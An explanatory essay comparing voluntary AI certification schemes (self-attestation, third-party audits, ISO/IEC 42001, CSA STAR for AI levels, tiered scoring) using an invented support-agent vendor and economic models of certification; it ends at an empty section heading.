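# Voluntary AI certification: self-attestation, third-party audit and management-system standards compared

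## What a voluntary AI certificate is and who stands behind it

Voluntary AI certification checks a company's AI, or how the company manages it, against published requirements that the company has no legal obligation to meet. A company that passes gets a certificate, a badge or an entry in a public registry, which it can show to customers. Some of these marks rest on an outside auditor's work and others only on the company's own word, but they can look much alike on a website. AI schemes borrow much of their procedure from older voluntary certifications, such as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management.

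### The buyer's problem

Tarnbrook, an invented company with 60 employees, sells a customer-support agent. The software reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds up to a limit. Tarnbrook rents the underlying language model from a large developer and adds instructions, a search over each client's help pages and a connection to the client's order system. A retailer considering the agent wants to know how often it promises refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow, whether a cleverly worded message can get it to reveal another customer's address, and whether anybody at Tarnbrook would notice either problem. Tarnbrook knows a fair amount about all this, but the retailer has seen only a sales demonstration.

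Economists call this an information asymmetry. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of the damage it can do, using second-hand cars as its example. Suppose that the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price, p, and only the owners of cars worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality p/2, which a buyer values at 3p/4, less than the price. The same holds at every price, so nobody sells a car.

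Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains, licences and certificates among the institutions that counteract the problem. Writing about schools that certify workers' talents, he added that the certifier must be credible. Although he did not use his numbers this way, we can use them to estimate roughly how credible it must be. Suppose a certifier marks every car of quality above 1. If it makes no mistakes, the marked cars average 1.5, buyers value them at 2.25, and even the owner of the best car will sell at a price of 2. Now suppose it also passes some of the cars below 1, and buyers know how many. Once it passes more than a fifth of them, buyers will no longer pay 2 and the owners of the best cars withdraw. Once it passes more than a quarter, trade in marked cars stops. These fractions come from a toy model and should not be applied to AI, but they illustrate how a certificate can be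 useful despite some errors, while a moderately lax one can be worthless even to the sellers who deserved it.

Real buyers have more ways to protect themselves than the buyers in Akerlof's model. The retailer can run a trial, call Tarnbrook's other clients, or write a penalty into the contract. The penalty is a guarantee in Akerlof's sense and puts the risk on the seller. A certificate is useful to the retailer only if it adds something to these protections.

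*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the whole argument to AI and is more exact about where certificates should help. It distinguishes "credence" attributes, which outsiders can establish only from many observations, from "Potemkin" attributes, which outsiders cannot establish without inside information. How often Tarnbrook's agent invents a refund policy is a credence attribute. Ten thousand conversations reveal far more about it than one does, and it is cheaper for one tester to run them all than for every retailer to do so separately. Whether Tarnbrook tested last month's update before releasing it is a Potemkin attribute, so somebody has to inspect the company's records to find out.

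Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways a certificate can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certified company does not meet the requirements, a problem that better auditing helps with. In means-ends decoupling, the company meets every requirement, but the requirements do little for the scheme's purpose, so better auditing does not help.

### Declarations and certifications

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually called ISO/IEC 17000 and published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An assessment is first-party if the provider of the thing being assessed carries it out. It is second-party if the assessor has a user's interest in the thing, as a purchaser does. It is third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

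The type of assessment depends on who controls the work. If Tarnbrook hires an outside consultant to audit its procedures on its behalf, that is still a first-party assessment. If the retailer sends in a security firm, that is a second-party assessment. A certificate that many buyers accepted would spare Tarnbrook from repeating the assessment with each of them.

After a successful assessment, someone can issue an attestation, a formal statement that the thing assessed meets the requirements. ISO/IEC 17000 calls this statement a declaration when it comes from the first party and a certification when it comes from a third party, but has no term for a second-party attestation. A company that attests to its own conformity has therefore made a declaration, not a certification. "Self-attestation", the more common name in AI schemes, means a declaration of this kind, where nobody outside the company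 has checked the facts.

Outside the standards committees, people use "certification" much more loosely. Cihon and colleagues count "self-certification" as a type of certification. Scheme owners often put the word "certified" on both self-attestations and third-party certifications, and a registry such as CSA STAR for AI, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, can hold both. "Accreditation" is also used loosely. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a consultancy's review for the British communications regulator, uses the word for checks on products as well as checks on the people who do the checking. A buyer therefore has to find out what was assessed and by whom. For the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a British security scheme in that review, the company assesses itself, its board verifies the answers and an outside assessor approves them. For Cyber Essentials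 Plus, a licensed certification body also carries out a technical audit and an on-site assessment.

Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification of AI systems as highly feasible but low on how well the mark matches the facts, because of the conflict of interest. They rated third-party certification of AI systems higher on that match, giving it "high" in their table but "medium" in their text. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on three interviews and on seven programmes and proposals, some of which had not started. The ratings are a reasonable hypothesis, but older schemes in other fields offer better evidence of how much difference a third party makes.

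ISO/IEC note that an attestation of either kind does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, so a retailer that suffers a loss from Tarnbrook's certified agent has whatever remedies its contract provides.

### The chain of trust

With a certificate, the retailer no longer has to judge Tarnbrook, but it has to judge the organisation that vouches for Tarnbrook, about which it may know even less. The usual remedy is to have another organisation check the certifier, which creates a chain of organisations, each vouching for the next.

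| Link | What it does | Standard for its work |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Writes the requirements and decides who may issue the mark | ISO/IEC 17067 (guidance on designing schemes) |
| Accreditation body | Assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Certification body, for management systems | Audits how an organisation manages a subject, and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
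| Certification body, for products, processes and services | Evaluates the product, process or service, and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Applicant | Meets the scheme's requirements and applies | The scheme's own requirements, for instance ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Buyer | Relies on the certificate | None |

People new to the field tend to mix up the standards, most of which apply to certification bodies rather than applicants. Tarnbrook has to meet something like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Its certification body has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which was written to secure the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC, 2015). According to UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation*, a body that certifies products, processes or services needs accreditation to 17065 instead, and 17024 covers bodies that certify people. UKAS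 is the British accreditation body, and ANAB does the same work in the United States.

Accreditation bodies, at the top of the chain, recognise one another's work, so an accredited certificate from one country carries weight in others. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran these arrangements for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran them for laboratories, until a single body, Global ACI, replaced both on 1 January 2026. It includes accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. The old marks remain valid for now. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives 1 January 2029 as the earliest likely end date, so buyers will see both sets of names for some years.

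The chain is weaker than the table suggests because nobody is required to use all of it. ISO publishes 42001 but issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo for certification. It also has no authority over certification bodies, and its *How much does a certification cost* states plainly that the ISO secretariat neither monitors nor endorses what they do. Accreditation is optional for certification bodies, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* confirms. A firm that nobody has examined could therefore sell Tarnbrook an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The lack of accreditation would not prove the certificate bad, and ISO makes the same point about unaccredited certifiers, but the buyer would again have to judge a firm it does not know.

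The roles in this chain can also overlap. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a scheme owner may itself be a certification body, and an accreditation body may draw its authority from a scheme owner rather than a government. Both arrangements are legitimate, but if one organisation writes the requirements, does the audits and issues the mark, with no accreditation body above it, the buyer is relying on that organisation's reputation.

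A SOC 2 report, which many software companies already have, gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, publishes the criteria, which cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. State boards license the accountants and other accountants review their work, with no accreditation body involved. The client receives a long, normally confidential document rather than a certificate. It contains the company's description of its system, the accountant's opinion and, in Type 2, the tests and their results. The company still gets a report if the accountant finds exceptions or qualifies the opinion, so "We have a SOC 2" is a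 weaker claim than it sounds until somebody reads the opinion. A buyer who does read it learns more than a one-page certificate would offer. The criteria apply to a company's controls over its systems and data, and don't test whether a support agent gives correct answers.

### What the certificate is about

So far the object of the certificate has stayed vague, and this is where buyers go wrong most easily. An AI certificate can be about an organisation's management, about its development process, or about how a particular AI system behaves. (It can also be about a person's skills, which is of less use to Tarnbrook's retailer.)

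If Tarnbrook seeks a management-system certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor will want to know who in the company is responsible for AI, which risks it has written down, how it chose the developer whose model it rents, what it did about the last serious complaint, and whether managers review these things. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, but nobody has to send the agent a test message. Tarnbrook could pass with an agent that still makes mistakes, as long as the company keeps track of them and acts on what it finds.

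A process certificate covers the engineering more directly. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, offers one for machine learning, and its auditors look at four processes: design, development, evaluation and maintenance (Delaborde, *AI Processes Certification*, 2023). At Tarnbrook they would ask whether the company had agreed acceptance criteria with the retailer before building anything, whether different people develop and evaluate the agent, whether the company can reproduce its test results, and how it monitors the agent after release. The certificate fits Tarnbrook awkwardly, because much of the development part concerns training data and the learning process, and for the underlying model, the developer that Tarnbrook rents from controls both. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024), written by an international group of experts, lists ready-made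 opaque models among the features of AI that existing certification methods handle badly, since these models are developed in a setting unconnected to the one where they are used.

The last route is to test the agent itself, as the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents does. A tester would send it thousands of ordinary and hostile messages, count the wrongful refunds and leaked addresses, and compare the counts with a limit. This comes closest to answering the retailer's original question, but the result applies only to the version and configuration tested. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group point out that AI systems change gradually from release to release and that their outputs are probabilistic, whereas product certification was developed for things that stay the same after testing. If Tarnbrook rewrites the agent's instructions, or its supplier replaces the model, the counts may no longer hold.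 Management and process certificates are less affected by such changes because they don't assess the agent's behaviour. LNE's process certificate, for example, runs for three years, with a follow-up audit in each of the first two.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute group, people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. Certifiers do not always discourage this. Delaborde, who headed LNE's AI evaluation department, wrote that the process certificate is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". Yet on its sales page, *ISO 42001 certification*, LNE recommends the same certificate as "reliably demonstrating the levels of performance, robustness, ethics" and explainability. Delaborde's description matches the audit. LNE's auditors check that Tarnbrook measured its agent's performance properly, which is valuable, but they do not measure it themselves.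 The certificate does not commit LNE to any particular error rate.

The expert group proposes joint certification, under rules that would combine an audit of the management system with an assessment of the specific product. *Conformity assessment*, from the British standards body BSI, describes similar product schemes outside AI, which start with testing and an assessment of the supplier's quality system, then keep checking both, with samples taken from the production line and the open market. For Tarnbrook, an auditor would examine the management system and a tester would examine the agent, returning after each significant update. The 60-person firm would have to pay for both.

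## Setting the tiers and the rules for reaching them

If Tarnbrook cannot afford both an audit of its management and a test of its agent, it may look for a scheme with levels, so it can start at a cheap one and move up later. The scheme owner has to decide whether a higher level means that somebody checked the company's claims more thoroughly or that the company did better. Buyers who confuse the two will draw the wrong conclusion from the badge.

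### Checked harder or scored higher

Suppose Tarnbrook states on a form that its agent gives away another customer's address in response to one hostile message in a thousand. A year later it pays a laboratory to repeat the test, and the laboratory finds the same rate. Tarnbrook has moved up an assurance tier, although the agent leaks addresses as often as before. If Tarnbrook then adds a filter that cuts the rate to one in fifty thousand, it could also move up a performance tier.

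The two levels of Cyber Essentials, the British security scheme, have the same technical requirements and differ only in assurance, because Plus adds an audit by the certification body. A company with the Plus badge may be no more secure than one with the basic badge, but its customers have more reason to believe that it meets the requirements.

A single ladder of tiers works badly when it has to express both how good a result is and how well it has been verified. Suppose one supplier reports its own leak rate as one in fifty thousand, while a laboratory has confirmed a rate of one in a thousand for its competitor. Which supplier deserves the higher tier depends on how far a buyer trusts the first one's report, and buyers will differ. If the scheme owner decides for everybody and gives one of them Gold and the other Silver, a buyer who sees only the tiers cannot tell what the leak rates were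 or who measured them. Adding points for having an audit to points for good results is worse, because it lets a company make up for a bad result by paying somebody to confirm it.

The obvious remedy is to publish both the performance tier and the assurance tier, for instance "Gold, self-declared" or "Silver, laboratory-tested". Four performance tiers and three assurance tiers make twelve combinations, which is clumsy on a badge, but a registry entry has room for both tiers.

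### STAR for AI: what Level 2 has meant

The levels of STAR for AI differ mainly in how much assurance they provide, and its owner, the Cloud Security Alliance, has already changed what the upper level involves. Every level uses the same list of requirements, the AI Controls Matrix. The July 2026 version has 247 controls and 320 questions in 18 security domains, according to an audit firm's guide, *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026). The matrix assigns each control to one or more of the parties able to operate it: the cloud provider, the model provider, the firm that connects models to other services, the application provider or the customer. This suits Tarnbrook better than a standard written for companies that do everything themselves, because Tarnbrook can mark the training of its rented model as another party's responsibility.

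The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the current levels. The routes to Level 2 build on an audit the company may already have under ISO/IEC 27001 (the information security management standard), ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2.

| Level | What the company needs | Who checks its AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A completed questionnaire on the matrix | Nobody outside the company |
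| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | The same questionnaire, with a passing grade | Software, which grades the written answers |
| Level 2, through ISO/IEC 27001 | A graded questionnaire and a security-management audit extended to the matrix | A certification body |
| Level 2, through ISO/IEC 42001 | A graded questionnaire and an AI-management audit extended to the matrix | A certification body |
| Level 2, through both standards | A graded questionnaire and both audits, extended to the matrix | A certification body |
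| Level 2, through SOC 2 | A graded questionnaire and a SOC 2 examination with added AI criteria | An accounting firm |

The automated grade at Level 1 rewards answers that are complete and clear and that show mature governance, but nobody visits Tarnbrook to check whether they are true. The grade therefore works more like a performance tier for the questionnaire than an assurance tier.

In August 2025, *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) described a coming upper level as a "provisional Level 2". Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, which owns the scheme. The level opened on 20 November 2025, and the alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) gives the rules of that version. A company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body, a completed questionnaire and a grade from the software. It could answer "yes"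 for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and set dates for closing them.

An outside auditor had therefore examined how the company managed AI. Only the software had reviewed the company's answers about specific AI controls, such as protection against poisoned training data. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might have looked at some of the same matters, but the rules did not require anyone to audit the company against the matrix. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two companies to reach the level. In the Cloud Security Alliance's launch statement (2025), Zendesk's head of security said that it gave customers "independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That was accurate about the management system, but a customer could easily have assumed that it also covered the answers about controls.

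In March 2026 the alliance published two documents that filled most of this gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) has certification bodies check the AI controls in the matrix as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, or both. On the SOC 2 route, an accounting firm checks them instead. Coalfire, an audit firm that offers the service, describes the examination as adding AI-specific criteria to the usual SOC 2 ones. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* pairs each kind of Level 2 audit with a questionnaire, which software still grades, but the grade is no longer the only outside check on the answers.

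The name stayed the same throughout, so a retailer looking at a Level 2 entry should find out when the company earned it, whether an auditor assessed the matrix, and which route the company took. An entry from the winter of 2025–26 may rest on the software's grade. The route matters because a company can now reach Level 2 by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, without ever having its AI management system audited against ISO/IEC 42001, which was impossible under the rules of November 2025.

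Applicants also need to be careful because descriptions of the old rules are still in circulation. Colby wrote in August 2026 that Level 2 requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an older Cloud Security Alliance page, *CSA STAR for AI*, states the same rule. *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), the alliance's own guide for applicants, is also from August 2026 and treats ISO/IEC 42001 as a prerequisite, with ISO/IEC 27001 added "where applicable". It covers setting up an AI management system, aligning it with the matrix, completing the questionnaire, an optional Level 1 listing, and preparing for and undergoing the audit. The current programme pages expressly offer the ISO/IEC 27001 route without ISO/IEC 42001, and they seem the better authority. Tarnbrook would still be wise to get its route confirmed in writing before it pays a certification body.

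Level 2 also includes a performance score. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) gives auditors a maturity model for scoring each area of control and pointing out improvements. Two companies with the same Level 2 badge could have quite different scores. The alliance's list of what a Level 2 company receives includes a certification, a registry entry and a badge but does not mention the score, so a buyer who wants it will probably have to ask.

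### Turning scores into levels

The Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a scheme in 2022 that did the opposite. Every applicant had to hire an outside auditor, and the levels depended only on the score. Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) sorts the questions into six dimensions: system operations, explainability, accountability, consumer protection, bias and fairness, and robustness. An AI system had to earn at least 50% of the available points in each dimension. If it did, the auditor added up all the points, and the percentage determined the level:

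| Share of all available points | Level |
|---|---|
| 50% to 59.9% | Certified |
| 60% to 69.9% | Silver |
| 70% to 79.9% | Gold |
| 80% or more | Platinum |

The sample questions in the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022) show what these percentages involved. There were 89 scored questions. Answers earned 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, labelled "needs improvement", "satisfactory", "good" and "excellent", although some questions went no higher than 3. The labels are misleading, because on the five-point questions a system with "satisfactory" answers throughout would get 20% and fail, while one with "good" answers throughout would get exactly 60% and earn Silver. The floor was also less strict than it sounds, since a dimension in which half the answers were excellent and the other half got nothing would reach 50% and pass.

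One of the sample questions asks who provides and modifies the AI system. An internal team that can modify it earns 5 points, a third party that can modify it earns 3, and a third party that cannot earns 0. The institute reasoned, plausibly, that a company in control of its system can correct errors faster. But Tarnbrook cannot modify the model it rents, so it might score 0 here even if the large developer's model were far safer than anything 60 people could build. Another question gives 1 point whether most aspects of the system have "some human support" or "no human support". Cihon and colleagues' means-ends decoupling can begin in details like these, where points no longer reflect what they are meant to measure.

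The institute also adjusted the questions and scoring to each use of AI. This made sense, since a hiring tool and a support agent can do different kinds of harm, but it meant that two Gold systems might have been assessed on different questions. The auditors were independent of the applicant, but the institute that trained and "accredited" them also wrote the requirements and settled unresolved disputes.

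The scheme is now part of the history of AI certification. The sample was marked as a preliminary draft, and in June 2022 the institute was still seeking recognition from the Standards Council of Canada as a scheme owner. An annual audit was supposed to replace each score, and a system that fell below the minimum would lose its certification for at least six months. A Gold logo without a recent audit therefore means very little. The scoring rule is still worth studying because anyone who designs performance tiers has to make the same choices.

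Consider a simplified version with five equally weighted dimensions and the same 50% floor and levels. One support agent scores 95 in four dimensions and 50 in the fifth, resistance to hostile messages. Its average is 86, so it earns Platinum. Another agent scores 69 in every dimension and earns Silver. A retailer choosing by level would pick the first agent, even though it only just meets the floor for resistance to hostile messages.

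If the scheme set the level by the weakest dimension instead, the order would reverse. The agent with the 50 would drop to Certified, and the agent with 69 throughout would keep its Silver. Some intermediate rules have less effect than one might expect. A geometric mean (multiply the five scores and take the fifth root) penalises uneven results, yet the lopsided agent still gets 83.6 and stays at Platinum. A floor that rises with the level has more effect. For example, if no dimension could be more than ten points below the level's threshold, Platinum would require at least 70 in every dimension, Gold 60 and Silver 50.

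| Rule | 95, 95, 95, 95 and 50 | 69 in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a floor of 50 | Platinum | Silver |
| Geometric mean, with a floor of 50 | Platinum | Silver |
| Average, with a rising floor | Silver | Silver |
| Weakest dimension | Certified | Silver |

The right rule depends on whether strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. Excellent documentation doesn't help a customer whose address the agent has given to a stranger, which is a good reason to base the level on the weakest part, at least for security. Clear explanations and an easy way to appeal might reasonably substitute for each other, so averaging does less harm there. The rule also affects what companies work on. Under averaging, the owner of the lopsided agent already has Platinum, so the badge gives it no reason to improve the 50, whereas under a weakest-part rule, raising that score would be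 the only way to reach a higher level.

But a weakest-part rule can deny companies a tier they deserve when the scoring is imprecise. Suppose a system barely deserves Gold in each of six dimensions, and the auditor has an independent one-in-ten chance of marking each one slightly too low. The system then has a 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, chance of missing Gold. Under averaging, errors in different dimensions tend to cancel out. A rising floor is probably the best compromise for most schemes, with a stricter floor for any dimension where failure could seriously hurt somebody. Under any of these rules, the scheme owner should also publish the separate scores, which takes almost no extra work and lets buyers apply their own rule.

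### Why sellers want tiers

Scheme owners may design tiers for buyers, but sellers usually choose the certifier, and economists have asked which kinds of grading sellers would want. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) starts from the fact that many certifiers, including academic journals, publish their acceptances but not their rejections.

In their basic model, a product is of high quality, low quality or so bad that nobody should buy it, and at first even the seller doesn't know which. Buyers won't consider a product without a certificate. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, and a lenient one passes everything except the products nobody should buy. Neither makes mistakes, and both keep to their announced disclosure policies. A seller rejected by the strict certifier can then go to the lenient one, but loses time.

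In an invented example that leaves out the hopeless products, half of the rest are of high quality and worth 100 to buyers, while the other half are worth 40. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and a delay costs the seller a tenth of the price. If all sellers go straight to the lenient certifier, its mark covers both kinds and they all get 70. Suppose one seller tries the strict certifier first. Half the time it passes and gets 100. The rest of the time it goes to the lenient certifier without disclosing the rejection, and gets 70 less the cost of delay, or 63. That averages 81.5, which is more than 70, so every seller will do the same. Buyers then realise that a lenient mark means a rejection somewhere else, and they pay only 40 for it. Each seller now gets an average of 68 (half of 100 plus half of 36), slightly less than if nobody had tried the strict certifier. No seller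 can gain by going straight to the lenient certifier alone, because its mark is now worth only 40.

As more sellers try for a higher tier first, the lower tier acquires a stigma, which gives the remaining sellers more reason to do the same.

Suppose a regulator now makes the strict certifier publish its rejections. A seller who tries it first will get 100 or 36, an average of 68, which is now less than the 70 from going straight to the lenient one. Sellers stay with the lenient mark and are better off. But buyers now see the same mark on both kinds of product, where they used to see two different marks, so the transparency rule leaves them knowing less. Farhi and colleagues proved that in this model, publishing rejections never hurts sellers as a group but can help or hurt buyers.

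A strict certifier would not choose to publish its rejections, because applicants would avoid it. If it has few competitors, it has another reason to keep rejections secret. Hiding them makes the lower mark look worse, which makes the strict certifier's mark more valuable.

A certifier can also escape the problem by offering grades. In the example, a certifier that reports exact quality lets its clients sell at once for 100 or 40. The average is 70 minus the extra cost of finer grading, which beats 68 if that cost is below 2. Farhi and colleagues found that grades become more likely when grading is cheap and sellers are impatient. Sellers must also not be "information-averse", which means preferring a vague mark to an exact one. A company is information-averse if it mainly wants buyers to accept its product and gains little from a higher grade. If large retailers only ask whether a supplier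 has a certificate, a weak supplier does best with a pass that doesn't distinguish it from strong ones, and sellers will favour schemes that offer only a pass.

The model leaves out much that matters for AI. AI auditors do make mistakes, so a rejected company may not deserve the stigma. A company can also use Level 1 of STAR for AI as a first step towards higher levels, rather than falling back on it after failing. Still, a retailer that sees Tarnbrook at Level 1 cannot tell from the level alone whether Tarnbrook has not yet tried for Level 2 or has tried and failed, so it would do well to ask.

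### When several tiers beat one pass mark

Farhi and colleagues took product quality as given in their basic model. A scheme owner usually hopes to raise quality, and an extra tier can help or hurt that effort. Fischer and Lyon (2019) examined this for environmental labels in *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition*. Their model has many small firms of two types, those that can improve cheaply and those that can improve only at high cost. Consumers cannot observe environmental quality. They all want more of it but differ in how much they will pay. In the model, setting a standard costs nothing and labels contain no errors. A label's sponsor is either an environmental NGO, which aims to maximize total environmental benefit, or an industry association, which aims to maximize total profit.

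A lower tier brings in firms that could never reach the upper one, but it also gives capable firms an easier label to choose. To keep them in the upper tier, the sponsor has to make that tier less demanding. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016, working-paper version) derives the exact trade-off for an NGO sponsor, in which each extra unit of stringency in the lower tier lowers the strictest upper-tier standard that capable firms will accept by one unit.

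Suppose capable firms would accept a standard of 10 if it were the only one, and the others can manage 3. With 30 capable firms and 70 others, a single strict label produces 30 × 10 = 300 units of improvement. Adding a lower tier at 3 forces the upper tier down to 7, but the total rises to 30 × 7 + 70 × 3 = 420. With 70 capable firms and 30 others, the strict label alone produces 700 units and the two tiers produce only 580. The totals are equal when half the firms are capable. If the less capable firms could manage 8, the NGO would do better to drop the upper tier and hold everyone to 8, which would produce 800. Several tiers are therefore useful when many firms find improvement expensive and the gap between firms is wide.

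An industry association that can set two standards, by contrast, never prefers one that all firms meet, and it tends to keep the lower tier weak so that its firms compete less with those in the higher tier. In the published version, the industry association never sets the standards that are best for society, while the NGO does under certain conditions.

When both sponsors run labels in the same market and each may offer only a single pass mark, several outcomes are possible, and competition can increase environmental protection. If each may offer several tiers, the only outcome is that both tiers exist and together give less protection than the NGO would have achieved alone. Fischer and Lyon found that this result also holds when new producers can enter the market.

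The model's results may not apply directly to AI schemes, because the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit with corporate members, fits neither kind of sponsor, and the levels of STAR for AI mostly concern assurance, which the model assumes is perfect. But the temptation to settle for a lower tier does seem to carry over. If Tarnbrook could pass a Level 2 audit but its clients accept a Level 1 questionnaire, it will probably stop at the questionnaire. A cheap lower tier attracts companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but also some that would otherwise have done more. A scheme owner needs at least a rough estimate of the size of each group before adding such a tier.

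### Whether buyers notice the number of tiers

All this theory assumes that buyers draw sensible conclusions from a label. Ansink and Klapwijk (2026), in *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, show how an additional tier can mislead them even when every label is correct. Two products have environmental scores of 0.18 and 0.22, and the better one costs a little more. Under a two-tier label, both fall in the same tier and the buyer takes the cheaper one. A new tier with its cut-off at 0.20 separates them. The buyer now sees a full tier between products that hardly differ, pays the higher price and may be worse off. Ansink and Klapwijk claim this only for products close to a new cut-off, not for additional tiers in general. The Responsible AI Institute's levels had the same weakness, since a product at 69.5% earned Silver and one at 70.5% earned Gold.

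They then tested how people respond, using 619 Americans recruited online in July 2020. Each respondent chose between rolls of rubbish bags that differed in price, thickness and an environmental label. For about half of them the label was red or green, and for the rest it could also be yellow. Compared with a red label, a green one raised the chance of choosing a product by about 6 percentage points with two tiers and about 21 points with three. Respondents who saw three tiers also paid more attention to price, and fewer of them used it as a clue to environmental quality (28%, against 43% with two tiers).

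The result for yellow may matter most to scheme owners. A yellow label raised the chance of choosing a product by about 17 points over red, compared with 21 for green. If buyers of AI treat Silver the same way, a company that reaches it has little to gain commercially from going on to Gold, even if the underlying work differs greatly.

The evidence is thin for that purpose. The choices were hypothetical, and when the researchers repeated a question, a quarter of the respondents changed their answer. The two versions of the survey ran at different times, and 75% of the two-tier group had a college education, compared with 64% of the three-tier group, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The experiment also measured only what people chose, not whether they ended up better or worse off. Above all, someone buying rubbish bags looks at the label for a few seconds, whereas a retailer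 about to give a support agent access to its customers' orders can ask Tarnbrook for the full score sheet.

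## Self-attestation: how it is done and how often it is accurate

That score sheet may contain only Tarnbrook's own answers. Many schemes start with self-attestation, and even at the audited level of STAR for AI, the company fills in a questionnaire about itself. An answer can be wrong because somebody lied, nobody checked it, it is out of date, or it describes a different system from the one the buyer is getting. There is little evidence yet on how often outside checks confirm AI companies' answers, so most of what we know comes from household appliances, defence contractors and office computers.

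### Filling in the questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix into yes-or-no questions. It contains the text of each control, one or more questions about it, labels for the AI lifecycle stage and asset type concerned, and a section where the company justifies its answers and provides evidence. One question is whether the company reviews its audit policies every year.

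*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives applicants four steps: identify the AI systems, select the controls that apply to the company's role, put them in place, and use the questionnaire to check the result. In the first step, Tarnbrook has to decide whether its answers cover only the support agent or also the AI tools its staff use internally. In the second, it has to work out which of the 13 controls on model security are its own responsibility. The large developer is responsible for protecting the rented model's files, but Tarnbrook is at least partly responsible for defending against prompt injection, in which hostile text gets the agent to ignore its instructions.

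No single employee can answer 320 questions from memory. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists security, governance, risk, compliance, procurement and audit teams as users of the matrix. In a firm of 60, three people may fill all those roles. A sensible arrangement is for the person who does the relevant work to draft each answer and for someone else to ask for evidence before the answer is submitted.

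The Cloud Security Alliance advised applicants in November 2025 to collect their policies, procedures, model documentation, risk assessments and data protection impact assessments. They should also record, for each control, where their responsibility ends and the customer's begins. A retailer may well find this record more useful than the badge, because it shows which precautions the retailer has to take itself.

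Tarnbrook then submits the questionnaire online, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes it in the STAR Registry with the company's level and badges. A retailer can read the individual answers there, but may have to ask Tarnbrook for the supporting documents.

Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014), which Zendesk has added to since joining the registry that year, shows what a buyer finds in practice. Zendesk sells customer-service software, so it is roughly the kind of company Tarnbrook competes with. In November 2026 its AI questionnaire was 12 months old and used version 1.0.2, which predates the current matrix. Its general cloud-security questionnaire was only four months old. Zendesk's Level 2 entry is based on the graded AI questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The description beside the entry is of a certification that also draws on ISO/IEC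 27001 and the matrix, but the entry's heading is the part to rely on.

Companies have to renew a Level 1 self-assessment every year. If they don't, the registry marks it "Deprecated" but leaves it up, as it did with the cloud questionnaire that AI-Pro filed in July 2025. A badge copied onto the company's website doesn't show that the assessment has lapsed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says a lapse does not necessarily mean non-compliance and suggests that buyers ask the company for an update.

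Yes-or-no questions also handle partial compliance badly. Suppose a control requires Tarnbrook to test every change to its agent before release. Last year it made 40 changes and tested all but two, which were urgent fixes. If it answered "no", it would give the same answer as a competitor that never tests anything. Under the November 2025 guidance on minor gaps, Tarnbrook could still answer "yes" if it disclosed the two missed tests and added a dated plan to fix the problem. The guidance was written for version 1.0.2, so anyone using version 1.1 should confirm that it still applies.

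The rule is reasonable, and it gets honest companies to disclose gaps they might otherwise leave out. But the guidance sets no threshold for "minor", and another company might use the word after testing only 25 changes out of 40. At Level 1, nobody outside the company checks whether it met its target date, either. A retailer should read the explanations rather than count the yeses, and compare them with the previous year's if it can get them. The comparison could show, for example, that a gap Tarnbrook promised to close by March was still open in November with a new target date, which a single questionnaire would not reveal.

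### A language model as grader

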